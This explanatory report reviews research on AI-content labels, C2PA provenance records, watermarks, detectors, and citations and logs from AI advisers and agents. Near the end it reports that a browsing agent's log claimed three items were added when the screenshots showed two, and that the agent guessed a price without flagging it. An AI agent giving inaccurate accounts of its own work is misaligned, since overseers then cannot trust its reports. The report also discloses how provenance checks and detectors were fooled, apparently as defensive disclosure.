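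Readers can reasonably take some reassurance from a missing warning, because fact-checkers have already flagged some of the false headlines, but they err if they take too much.

A missing AI label is even weaker evidence, because the reader has to infer both that an unlabelled picture is a real photograph and that a claim with a real photograph is true. The first inference fails if the platform has missed an AI image, and the second fails for the mansion post.

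*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works*, which also tested political images, found only limited evidence of this effect. Seeing labelled AI images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but it also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. People learned from the labels where an image came from, but the labels did not change how true they thought it was.

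Results also differ on whether labels affect how people judge unlabelled items. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Höltervennhoff and colleagues say that the headline experiments found no effect on unlabelled items, and suggest that images may mislead people differently from text.

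Implied truth may not explain the results for photographs. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) quotes Höltervennhoff suggesting that warnings about AI may cause people to overlook other kinds of misinformation. The last row of the first table offers some support. If people took a missing label as a sign of truth, they should have believed more true claims with photographs as well as more false ones, but belief in the true claims hardly changed. Paying less attention to photographs could make people miss more false claims without making them believe more true ones. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, so this evidence is only suggestive.

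If people misunderstand a missing label, platforms could help by explaining it more clearly, although the fact-checking research suggests that this may not be enough. If labels instead draw attention away from photographs, people who understand what a missing label means could still fail to check the photographs.

### A thousand posts

Many false posts can go undetected when they have no label. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000 posts, 200 have AI images and 800 have photographs. Half of the posts with AI images are false, as are 80 of those with photographs. If the platform labels 60% of the AI images, at the same rate for true and false posts, 120 of the 180 false posts have no label.

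*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which 61% of test uploads carrying standard AI-provenance signals received labels.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image with label | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| AI image without label | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Photograph | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All posts | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 false posts, 120 have no label, and half of the labelled posts are true. Among unlabelled posts, 13.6% (120 of 880) are false, compared with 18% of all posts. Even if every AI image were labelled, the 80 false posts that use photographs would still have no label.

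A reader who believes everything on this platform makes 180 mistakes. A reader who treats the label as proof that a post is false, and believes all unlabelled posts, also makes 180, because they correctly reject 60 false claims but also reject 60 true ones.

It would be better to treat the label as a reason to check. A reader who checks the 120 labelled posts and judges each one correctly finds 60 false claims, whereas checking 120 posts at random would find about 22. This reader could become much less careful with unlabelled posts before labels did harm. Suppose they would spot 40% of all false posts without labels, or 72 of the 180. With labels, they already find 60, so they would believe more false claims than before only if they spotted fewer than 12 of the other 120, or 10%.

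The experiment suggests that most people don't use labels this well. Applying the changes in the first table to the invented platform gives about three fewer mistakes on false posts with AI images, five more on true posts with AI images, and three more on false posts with photographs, for a total of about five extra mistakes per 1,000 posts. But the table also shows a gain of about one percentage point on true posts with photographs. If that gain is real, it would prevent about six mistakes among the 720 such posts, which would cancel out the extra ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether labels would help or harm people on a platform like this, but it suggests that the average effect would be small.

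The example also assumes that labels are applied equally to true and false posts. Where platforms rely on users to declare AI images, people who want to deceive others have less reason to declare theirs. Suppose the platform still labels 120 posts, but 90 are true and only 30 are false, leaving 150 false posts unlabelled. A reader who rejects labelled posts and believes the rest makes 240 mistakes, 60 more than if they had ignored the labels.

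Even honest users may have reasons not to declare AI images. *Drowning in AI Slop (2026)*, a study of how platforms label AI content, cites research in which people engaged less with labelled posts, which could discourage disclosure. One creator interviewed by LeeYouk had not disclosed using AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, partly because viewers might assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

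### Credentials and trust in news sources

Content Credentials can give readers much more information than an AI label. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested them with 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). Each person saw previews of six news articles, three from a widely trusted source in their country and three from a less trusted one. In Britain, the two sources were BBC News and *The Sun*.

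The pictures came with either no credentials, a small logo, basic details such as the photographer and date, or a full record that included how the source had verified and edited the picture. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they generally trusted information from the source. Compared with no credentials, the logo raised trust by 0.13 points, the basic details by 0.29 and the full record by 0.50. The logo alone did not increase trust in the American sources.

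More trust is an improvement only if the sources deserve it. The researchers used only genuine stock or editorial images and deliberately excluded AI-generated ones. The experiment can't show that credentials help people distinguish reliable pictures from unreliable ones, because a tool that made people trust everything more would have produced the same result.

Some of the details in the credentials weren't genuine either. Where the researchers could not find information about a picture, they filled it in themselves, and they used standard placeholder text for the edits. This helped make the previews comparable, but it meant that participants gained trust partly from unverified details. People usually can't check a photographer's name or an editing history themselves, so a detailed record may reassure them whether or not it is accurate.

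People who saw more detailed credentials also trusted the source more, even though the credentials described only the images. They rated the images as more credible, and this statistically accounted for the increase in trust. The increase was slightly larger for less trusted sources. This might fairly help a source whose poor reputation is undeserved, but it might also help one that attaches genuine photographs to misleading articles.

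### Damaged records and honest pictures

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in Britain and the United States a copy of a Twitter feed with seven images and two videos. The feed included deceptive pictures. Participants rated how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it, then rated both again with records of the item's origin and editing available.

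The provenance records exposed pictures made by combining several others. Agreement with false claims about these pictures fell by 0.92 points on a five-point scale for lifestyle content and by 0.82 points for national content, such as politics. These substantial corrections are the best evidence here that provenance tools can improve judgement. The records helped because they included the original pictures, and the claims were mostly about what the combined pictures showed.

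Records were less useful when a genuine picture came with a misleading claim. One item was a real photograph of a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano but probably landed about 10 km away. An editing record can show that nobody altered the photograph, but not where the meteor landed. For lifestyle items without substantial alterations, people's agreement with the claims rose by 0.21 points after they saw the records, but their ratings were no more accurate on average.

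Records that appeared incomplete or invalid caused a different kind of mistake. A record is incomplete if someone edited the file with software that did not update its history, and invalid if someone tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain these terms, because they wanted to see people's first reactions to them. About half the participants saw a feed in which some records had these problems.

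| Honest media: record shown | Change in agreement with the true claim |
|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed without faulty records | +0.02 |
| Normal, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.24 |

People became much less willing to believe true claims when the record was faulty. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. This is a serious concern for incomplete records, because honest editors will often use software that doesn't support the standard. Doubt is more reasonable when the record is invalid, because tampering is suspicious even if the picture turns out to be accurate.

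The exact size of these effects is uncertain because they were measured on very few items. In the mixed feeds, for example, each of the three news articles had a different kind of record. But other participants saw the same items with normal records, so the large falls are unlikely to come only from the items themselves or from rating them twice.

Faulty records also seemed to make normal ones more reassuring. People rated the same items slightly higher when the feed also contained incomplete or invalid records, by 0.08 points for trust and 0.09 for agreement with the claim. This resembles the implied truth effect, except that a normal record, rather than a missing warning, reassured people.

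Neither experiment on credentials tested how people judge pictures that lack them in a feed where other pictures have them. Such mixed feeds will be common while only some cameras and programs produce signed credentials. People might come to distrust ordinary photographs without credentials, which would be the opposite of the problem with AI labels.

### What labels prevent

In several experiments, labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, each of whom saw one misleading post with an AI image. Labels reduced belief in the false claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

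Every post in those experiments was misleading, so any label that increased doubt would count as a success. A label that increases doubt about a true claim can do harm. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants took the label to mean that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false.

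The British experiment in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) gives a better idea of how the general public reacts, because it drew people at random from postal addresses instead of relying on volunteers. In mid-2024, 3,861 people saw an article about universal basic income, about half of them with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no clear effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

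The lack of a wider effect is some reassurance for people who fear that labels will make the public distrust everything, though each participant saw only one article. The published estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among participants who read no explanation of generative AI, and by about 0.08 points among those who first read a short one. If growing familiarity with AI has the same effect in daily life, people may become less likely to reject true content because of a label, but labels may also protect them less from false content.

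Labels can also fail to influence people who believe them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labelling them as the work of an AI or a human expert made no difference, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. Most participants believed the labels. Ignoring them may have been reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Provenance matters more for an image offered as proof that something happened, because the image's value as evidence depends on where it came from.

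The Debrief reports on a smaller experiment in which more than 400 people judged posts about science. An AI label made misinformation more credible and reduced trust in correct information. This contradicts the larger experiments on misleading images. Readers might see AI as an authority on science but not as a reliable source of news pictures, although that is speculation.

### Would different wording help?

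Wittenberg and colleagues compared process labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how the content was made, with harm labels, which warn that it could mislead people. In their first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief in false claims by 0.14 standard deviations, while a label saying that the media was manipulated reduced it by 0.27. A label saying that fact-checkers had found the content false reduced it by 0.23, though that was not significantly more than the AI label.

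The second experiment combined the two approaches in a label saying that an image was AI-generated and could mislead people. This label reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Both parts of the label contributed, but neither made the other more effective. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with a post.

Harm labels could avoid some of the mistakes that process labels cause. A platform could put them on misleading posts with real photographs, such as the mansion post, and not on true posts with AI images. On the invented platform, labelling 120 of the 180 false posts and no true ones would leave 60 false posts unlabelled, compared with 120 under the original scheme.

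But a platform can't base a harm label on provenance alone. Someone has to decide whether the post is misleading, which takes longer than reading a signed record or detecting a watermark and is more likely to cause political disputes. Harm labels would also bring back the implied truth effect in its original form. Readers would have a better reason to trust an unlabelled post, but they could still trust it too much if fact-checkers had not checked it.

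Labels could also give more detail about how someone used AI. LeeYouk presents a prototype that lets creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why. The 15 viewers who tried it used this information to judge posts and became more aware of partial edits, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust the content. In earlier research that LeeYouk cites, detailed disclosures on news articles led people to check sources more but also to trust the news less. The extra checking is more useful to readers than the lower trust, because checking can correct both too much trust and too little.

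## How do provenance signals fail?

In the experiments on labels and credentials, researchers controlled which pictures carried a signal and what it showed. In real use, a signal depends on cameras, editing programs, websites and checking software, and a fault in any of them can mislead the reader.

### How software checks a signed record

The software that checks Content Credentials is known as a validator. Young and colleagues describe three steps:

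1. The validator looks for a signed record in the file.
2. It checks the signature and the signer's certificate, a digital document that links a signing key to a company or device. The certificate must be valid and appear on a list of trusted signers.
3. It computes a hash of the file and compares it with the hash in the record. Unlike the soft hashes in fingerprinting, this "hard" hash changes if anyone alters a single bit of the data it covers.

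If a news agency signs a photograph of a flood and someone later paints out a boat, the hashes no longer match. If someone instead rewrites the agency's description in the record, the signature is no longer valid. A file that passes all three steps should therefore still have the content the agency signed and the agency's own statements about it.

How much to trust those statements depends partly on where the signing happened. When a company generates and signs an image on its own servers, outsiders have little chance to interfere. The owner of a personal computer controls every program on it, including the one that writes the record, so passing the check is weaker evidence that the statements are true. Young and colleagues consider phones easier to secure than computers, and they want cameras to have protected hardware for signing. Certificates under the standard have carried a security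 level since January 2026, but when Young and colleagues wrote, there was no guidance on how to show those levels to the public.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps even in the guarantee that nobody has changed the file. Partly for privacy, the C2PA standard lets signers leave some data outside the hash. The researchers changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced a record's timestamp, and validators did not detect the change. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

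Young and colleagues, by contrast, rate a validated record as "high confidence". The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because the high rating assumes secure signing and an up-to-date list of trusted signers, while Golaszewski and colleagues tested the validators people can use now.

### Recovering a lost record

When a screenshot or an upload strips the record from a file, a validator can use the identification number in a watermark to find a stored copy of the record. It then compares the file's hash with the hash in that copy. If they match, the content is exactly what the signer signed, and the evidence is as good as if the record had never been removed.

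If the hashes don't match, the content has changed, though often only because a website compressed the picture. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that compressing a file or converting its format breaks the match even when the picture looks the same. A recovered record is therefore strong evidence only when a website has removed the record and left the content unchanged. Otherwise, it suggests that the picture came from a signed original but doesn't show what has changed since.

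A validator can also search for a stored record by fingerprint, but a match is weaker evidence. Unrelated pictures occasionally have matching fingerprints, and a fingerprint may stay the same when someone removes a small but important detail.

Young and colleagues worked out what a validator could find if a company generated and signed its media in the cloud, added a watermark and stored a fingerprint. They listed 60 combinations of results and rated 20 of them as high confidence. Their list breaks down like this:

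| Best evidence available | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attached record matches the file | 16 | High |
| Watermark leads to a stored record that matches the file | 4 | High |
| Watermark leads to a stored record that does not match | 10 | Low |
| Fingerprint match only | 18 | Lowest |
| None of these | 12 | None |

In six of the 18 fingerprint cases, the hard hash in the stored record matches the file exactly. It isn't clear why this match should count for so much less than one found through a watermark, since the hash is equally hard to fake in both cases.

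Only 20 of the 60 types of result reach high confidence, which The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls sobering. Some types will be far more common than others, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of files can pass. Sixteen of the 20 have an intact attached record and differ only in the results of the other two checks. If 90% of files had an intact record, at least 90% would get a high-confidence result. For now, Young and colleagues expect most files to give no usable evidence, because few carry C2PA records.

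### Missing records

C2PA states that its standard does not protect against someone removing a record completely. People who rely on AI labels can then make an omission error by accepting an unmarked AI image.

For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label AI content, but they did so inconsistently. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best but still missed some of it.

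Provenance records on genuine content can also fail, sometimes just because of age. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a provenance record that stops working after a year is of limited use for them. A voter who checked the image after it stopped validating might also conclude that someone had tampered with it.

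### Real photographs marked as AI

A wrong AI label can lead a reader to reject a genuine photograph, which is a commission error. Very small edits can trigger such a label. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) describes removing a speck of dust from a beach photograph with Adobe's Generative Fill tool, after which Instagram labelled the photograph "Made with AI". Photoshop's older retouching tools could produce the same picture without triggering the label, so the label depended on which tool the photographer chose.

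Meta, which owns Instagram, has since changed the wording. According to its *Labeling AI Content*, the labels now read "AI info", and Meta began adding them when it detected standard AI markers in a file or users declared that they had used AI. The new wording is less likely to suggest that AI made the whole picture, but it doesn't show how much of the picture AI changed.

The complaints returned in 2026. In September, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that Instagram was putting an "AI Content" label on photographs after ordinary edits, such as removing the background in the design program Canva, while leaving some AI-generated images unlabelled. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) reported the same two problems. These accounts show that the errors happen but not how often.

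Such errors now do photographers more harm. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of realistic AI content that its creators had not declared, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). Images with minimal edits don't need a label under the new rules. Creators who lose reach can either declare that they used AI or ask for a review. If reviews are slow, a photographer whose genuine picture Meta has wrongly detected as AI may get its audience back fastest by falsely declaring it to be AI.

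### AI images with a camera's signature

The opposite error is to accept an AI image because its record identifies it as a photograph. In September 2025, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III, a camera that supports Content Credentials, to obtain a valid Nikon signature for a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Horshack was testing the system and published the result, so the case does not show that anyone had used the flaw to deceive the public.

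Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. Revoking a certificate helps only if validators check for revocation. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

Months after Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid. Another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation. The C2PA standard makes checking for revocation optional because looking up a certificate online can compromise a user's privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues want to make the check compulsory and recommend a more private way to do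 it.

This kind of failure is most dangerous for people who check carefully, because readers who ignore provenance records can't be misled by them. A picture editor who sees a valid camera signature has a good reason to stop looking, and may skip other checks, such as contacting the photographer or looking for pictures of the same event from another angle.

Comparing signals can expose some false records. Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image can carry a valid record that doesn't mention AI while its watermark identifies it as AI-generated. Each check passes on its own. The researchers knew of no working system that compared the two results, so they built one and tested it on 3,500 images. It classified every image correctly, including those they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

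The researchers got that perfect score under favourable conditions. They used one image generator and one watermark, and knew which watermark to look for. The comparison also can't identify an AI image that has no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

### Accurate records, misleading displays

A display can mislead people even when everything in the provenance record is true. Young and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial edit with AI. The new record correctly includes the use of AI, but if a platform shows only that fact, readers may dismiss the whole photograph. This is automation bias, and a more accurate record would not prevent it.

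Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture was edited, with a small copy of the original if possible. Readers could then see, for example, that AI had changed a patch of sky but not the people. They also want social networks to let users download the full record, because a feed has little room for it.

C2PA warns that the label "Made with AI" does not distinguish a fully generated image from a lightly edited one. Its display guidance also notes that a camera may have recorded a photograph's location, or someone may have typed it in later, and the two look equally reliable unless the display distinguishes them. The guidance adds that some displays have summarised only the latest record in a file's history, which can hide an earlier edit or error.

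Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that people who take a visible watermark at face value may not check the signed record. Visible marks are also easy to forge, so people could rely on the least secure signal and overlook the signed record, which is the most secure.

### Should the public see weaker evidence?

Young and colleagues advise companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Weaker ones, such as possible fingerprint matches, would go to forensic investigators, who know how these tools fail and can combine the results with other evidence. If a company shows weaker results to the public, it should clearly separate them from the high-confidence ones.

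C2PA recommends showing more than Microsoft does. Suppose a photographer signs a picture in the camera and then brightens it in a program that doesn't support the standard. A website following C2PA's guidance might still show the camera's record, with a warning that the history is incomplete. If the website followed Microsoft's advice, most readers would see no record. The organisations also differ on a valid record from an unrecognised signer, which C2PA would show with a warning.

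In Feng and colleagues' experiment, incomplete provenance records led people to doubt honest pictures. This gives some support to Microsoft's caution, although explaining "incomplete" clearly might have reduced the harm.

But hiding weaker results means more genuine content appears without a record. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of such content as records become common. They are particularly concerned about people who document human rights abuses without access to secure provenance tools. They suggest that, if this scepticism grows, validators may need to state openly when they cannot establish provenance. Hiding a failed result also removes a warning, because a file whose record no longer matches looks the same as one that never had a record.

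Whether to show a weaker signal depends on how often it is right and on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that a share q of these signals are right, each correct one does an amount of good b, and each wrong one does an amount of harm c. Showing them is worthwhile on balance if:

q × b > (1 − q) × c

If 95% of provenance signals are correct, showing them does more good than harm unless a wrong signal is more than 19 times as harmful as a correct one is helpful. A wrong signal could easily be that harmful on a forged picture during an election, but this is less likely on holiday photographs, so the same rule for showing signals may not suit every kind of content.

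A strict rule makes sense in a feed, because someone scrolling has little time to interpret a partial match. But someone who uploads a picture to a checking site has already decided to investigate, and a blank result doesn't help them.

Microsoft had not committed to following the advice across its own products, according to The Decoder. The article also quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at UC Berkeley who did not take part in the study. He thought industry-wide adoption would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, although skilled individuals and governments could still get around the tools.

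### AI-content detectors

When a file has no record or watermark, people can use an AI-content detector. It looks for traces of AI generation in the content itself, so it can work on images from generators that add no provenance information, but its answer is always a probability.

Detectors vary widely in quality. Young and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's own could be about 95% accurate on output from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research on freely available detectors in which, on difficult test sets, fewer than 70% of the images flagged as AI-generated really were. In other research, deliberate attacks left some detectors catching fewer than 30% of deepfakes. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on such attacks cut their success rate from 41% to 2%, though the researchers expect this to stop only less sophisticated attackers.

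As with the prescription checker, the base rate matters. If 20 of the 1,000 pictures a newsroom checks are AI-generated, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind will flag 19 AI images and 49 real photographs.

A detector's score can help people judge how uncertain a result is, but attackers can use it to learn how to avoid detection. Young and colleagues therefore suggest giving trusted partners only a "fake" or "real" verdict. This protects the detector, but it makes a borderline result look as certain as a clear one.

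Young and colleagues also argue, without measuring the effect, that people trust a detector more the better it performs, so its remaining errors may do the most damage, especially when it misses a fake. This is plausible for each individual error, but a better detector also makes fewer errors. The following invented figures, for 1,000 fake pictures, show how these effects can balance if people believe half the fakes when they have no detector and reject every picture that a detector flags.

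| | Older detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes missed in ordinary use | 300 | 50 |
| Share of missed fakes that people believe | 50% | 95% |
| Fakes believed in ordinary use | 150 | 48 |
| Fakes missed under attack | 700 | 700 |
| Fakes believed under attack | 350 | 665 |

In ordinary use, people with the better detector are almost twice as likely to believe each fake it misses, but they believe less than a third as many fakes overall. Their greater trust would increase total harm only if each fake they believed did more than three times as much damage, perhaps because newspapers relied on the detector's result and published the fake.

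Under attack, the better detector does more harm than the weaker one. People using it believe 665 fakes, compared with 500 if they had no detector. The attack makes both detectors equally poor, but people still trust the better one more because of its record on ordinary pictures. High accuracy in tests therefore makes a detector more dangerous when that accuracy doesn't carry over to the pictures that matter most.

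False alarms can also help people dismiss real evidence. Young and colleagues note that people are using detection results this way, and cite Mahsa Alimardani's January 2026 article in *The Atlantic* about doubt and disinformation in Iran. Alimardani argued that both AI manipulation and the suspicion of it help those with the most to hide. Even a correct result can have this effect. If someone circulates an AI-generated copy of a real picture and a detector rightly flags the copy, people may reject the original.

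Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy defence against a false claim that a real picture is fake. Someone who films a protest on an older phone will usually have no such signature, so a validator that shows only high-confidence results will show nothing to support them.

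## Do citations and process records help people check an AI adviser?

An AI system's advice can also come with provenance, such as source citations, supporting passages or a log of the steps behind it. People can use these to check the advice, but they may also take them as a sign that they don't need to.

A citation can make an answer quicker to check while also making the user less likely to check it. Suppose an AI research tool is wrong in 5% of answers, a check catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. A check then prevents an average of four minutes of wasted time, so it isn't worthwhile if finding the source takes ten minutes. A citation that cuts this to two minutes makes checking worthwhile. But if the citation also convinces the user that only 1% of answers are wrong, they will expect a check to save less than a minute and still won't do it.

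In *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026) define verification cost as the time and effort needed to assess an output. They group AI failures into unsupported statements, unstable answers and systematic distortions such as bias. Citations mainly make unsupported statements easier to find. A reader could check every link in a biased summary, find that each page supports the sentence beside it, and still miss the bias.

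### Citations that few people look at

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random links from other participants' questions.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. That figure probably overstates how much they checked, since they could see an address without reading the page.

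According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the detailed results are less clear. People rated answers with random citations lower than answers with valid ones. When they had looked at the random citations, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Random citations may therefore have raised trust mainly among people who didn't look at them.

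The main result is also less certain than the statistics suggest. Ding and colleagues assigned conditions by person rather than by answer, but they compared about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person.

But a larger experiment supports their conclusion. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) tested a representative US sample and found that links and citations increased trust in AI search even when they were wrong or made up. On average, people still trusted AI search less than traditional search.

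Clicks are a poor measure of checking. *Human Trust in AI Search* found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who looked at citations trusted the answers less. So a deployer who sees many clicks on citations can't tell whether users are checking the answers or just looking for more to read.

Extra trust does harm only when the answer is wrong, and Ding and colleagues did not compare trust with accuracy. Checking one answer in ten could be sensible if people chose the answers most likely to be wrong.

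In this experiment, the researchers added even the valid citations after the chatbot had written each answer, by searching Google for related pages and attaching the top results. Such pages can corroborate an answer, but they are not its provenance, and a reader can't tell the difference from a numbered link.

### Passages that reproduce the answer

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) set a stricter standard for supporting passages. A passage counts as verifiable provenance if a model that reads only that passage gives an answer with the same meaning as the one it gives after reading the full text. The passage is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

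The researchers work with journalists who are building a database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. An AI model can extract the officers' names, but the journalists often read through documents dozens of pages long to be sure of its answers.

Asking a model where it found an answer doesn't reliably save people the work of checking it. Lin and colleagues asked three models to identify the sentences that supported their answers. Those sentences reproduced the answer 65% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models, and current ones may do better.

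The researchers' own software, BLIP, repeatedly removes text and asks the question again until it has a minimal passage. Its passages always reproduce the answer, because BLIP rejects any that don't. Across five collections of documents, the passages averaged between 3% and 12% of the text, and finding one cost slightly more than asking the original question.

Eight people then tried BLIP on a police report and on legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from a standard retrieval method. They said BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the other method. Without a passage, they typically ran two keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches.

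This is encouraging, but Lin and colleagues measured how useful people found the passages, not how many wrong answers they caught. A passage can also reproduce a wrong answer, because the model may misread it the same way it misread the full document. Participants were dissatisfied mainly with passages that a person and the model could interpret differently. One passage about the use of force listed a man as both "involved officer" and "reporting officer", which left it unclear whether he had used force himself, though more context might have helped.

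A passage can mislead people if the important evidence is somewhere else. Suppose page 3 of a file names an officer and page 30 corrects the name. If the model misses the correction, a minimal passage may contain only the text from page 3, which will look like complete support for the wrong name. BLIP can return several passages, but it searches for passages that support the same answer.

### Logs of an agent's steps

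An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, so it can leave a much longer record. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use such records in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser, describes its actions in a text log and saves screenshots.

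In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants ended up with a wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The log was sometimes wrong. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A text log is the agent's own account of its work, so it can repeat the agent's mistakes. Screenshots are better evidence, but checking them takes time. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

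#### Three ways to display the record

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short written account linked its claims to screenshots. A checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met and listed the assumptions behind its answer. Participants could also open the full log.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
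|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Account with linked screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

People who accepted wrong answers often defended them by saying the process looked reasonable. One participant wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer. To calculate the aquarium savings, it makes sense to look up the prices, multiply the daily price by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes, but the result may be wrong if one of the prices is a guess. The flowchart emphasised the plan more than the other displays did, and people using it caught the fewest errors.

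The checklist's advantage is uncertain, because each display came with different tasks and some may have been harder. It beat the flowchart by only six judgements. People also took longest with it and opened the full log more often, so some of the benefit may have come from extra checking.

All three displays had another limitation. As one participant said, "We can only validate by the path they go through". A record of the pages an agent visited can help someone find a mistake on one of them, but it won't show a better source that the agent never opened. Participants wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and what other options it had.

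#### Faster checking and more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant parts of the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original log. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the original log. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the recovery rate was 54% in both cases, not much better than guessing. The totals differ because participants rejected right answers twice with the original log and never with the new display.

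When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A confident reviewer may be less likely to ask a colleague or look again, although the study didn't test this.

The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's log. They ticked any requirement the log showed as complete, even when the agent had not met it, so anyone who relied on a tick was relying on the agent's account of its own work.

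Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life. No group judged answers without a log, so the study can't show whether people do better with one.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

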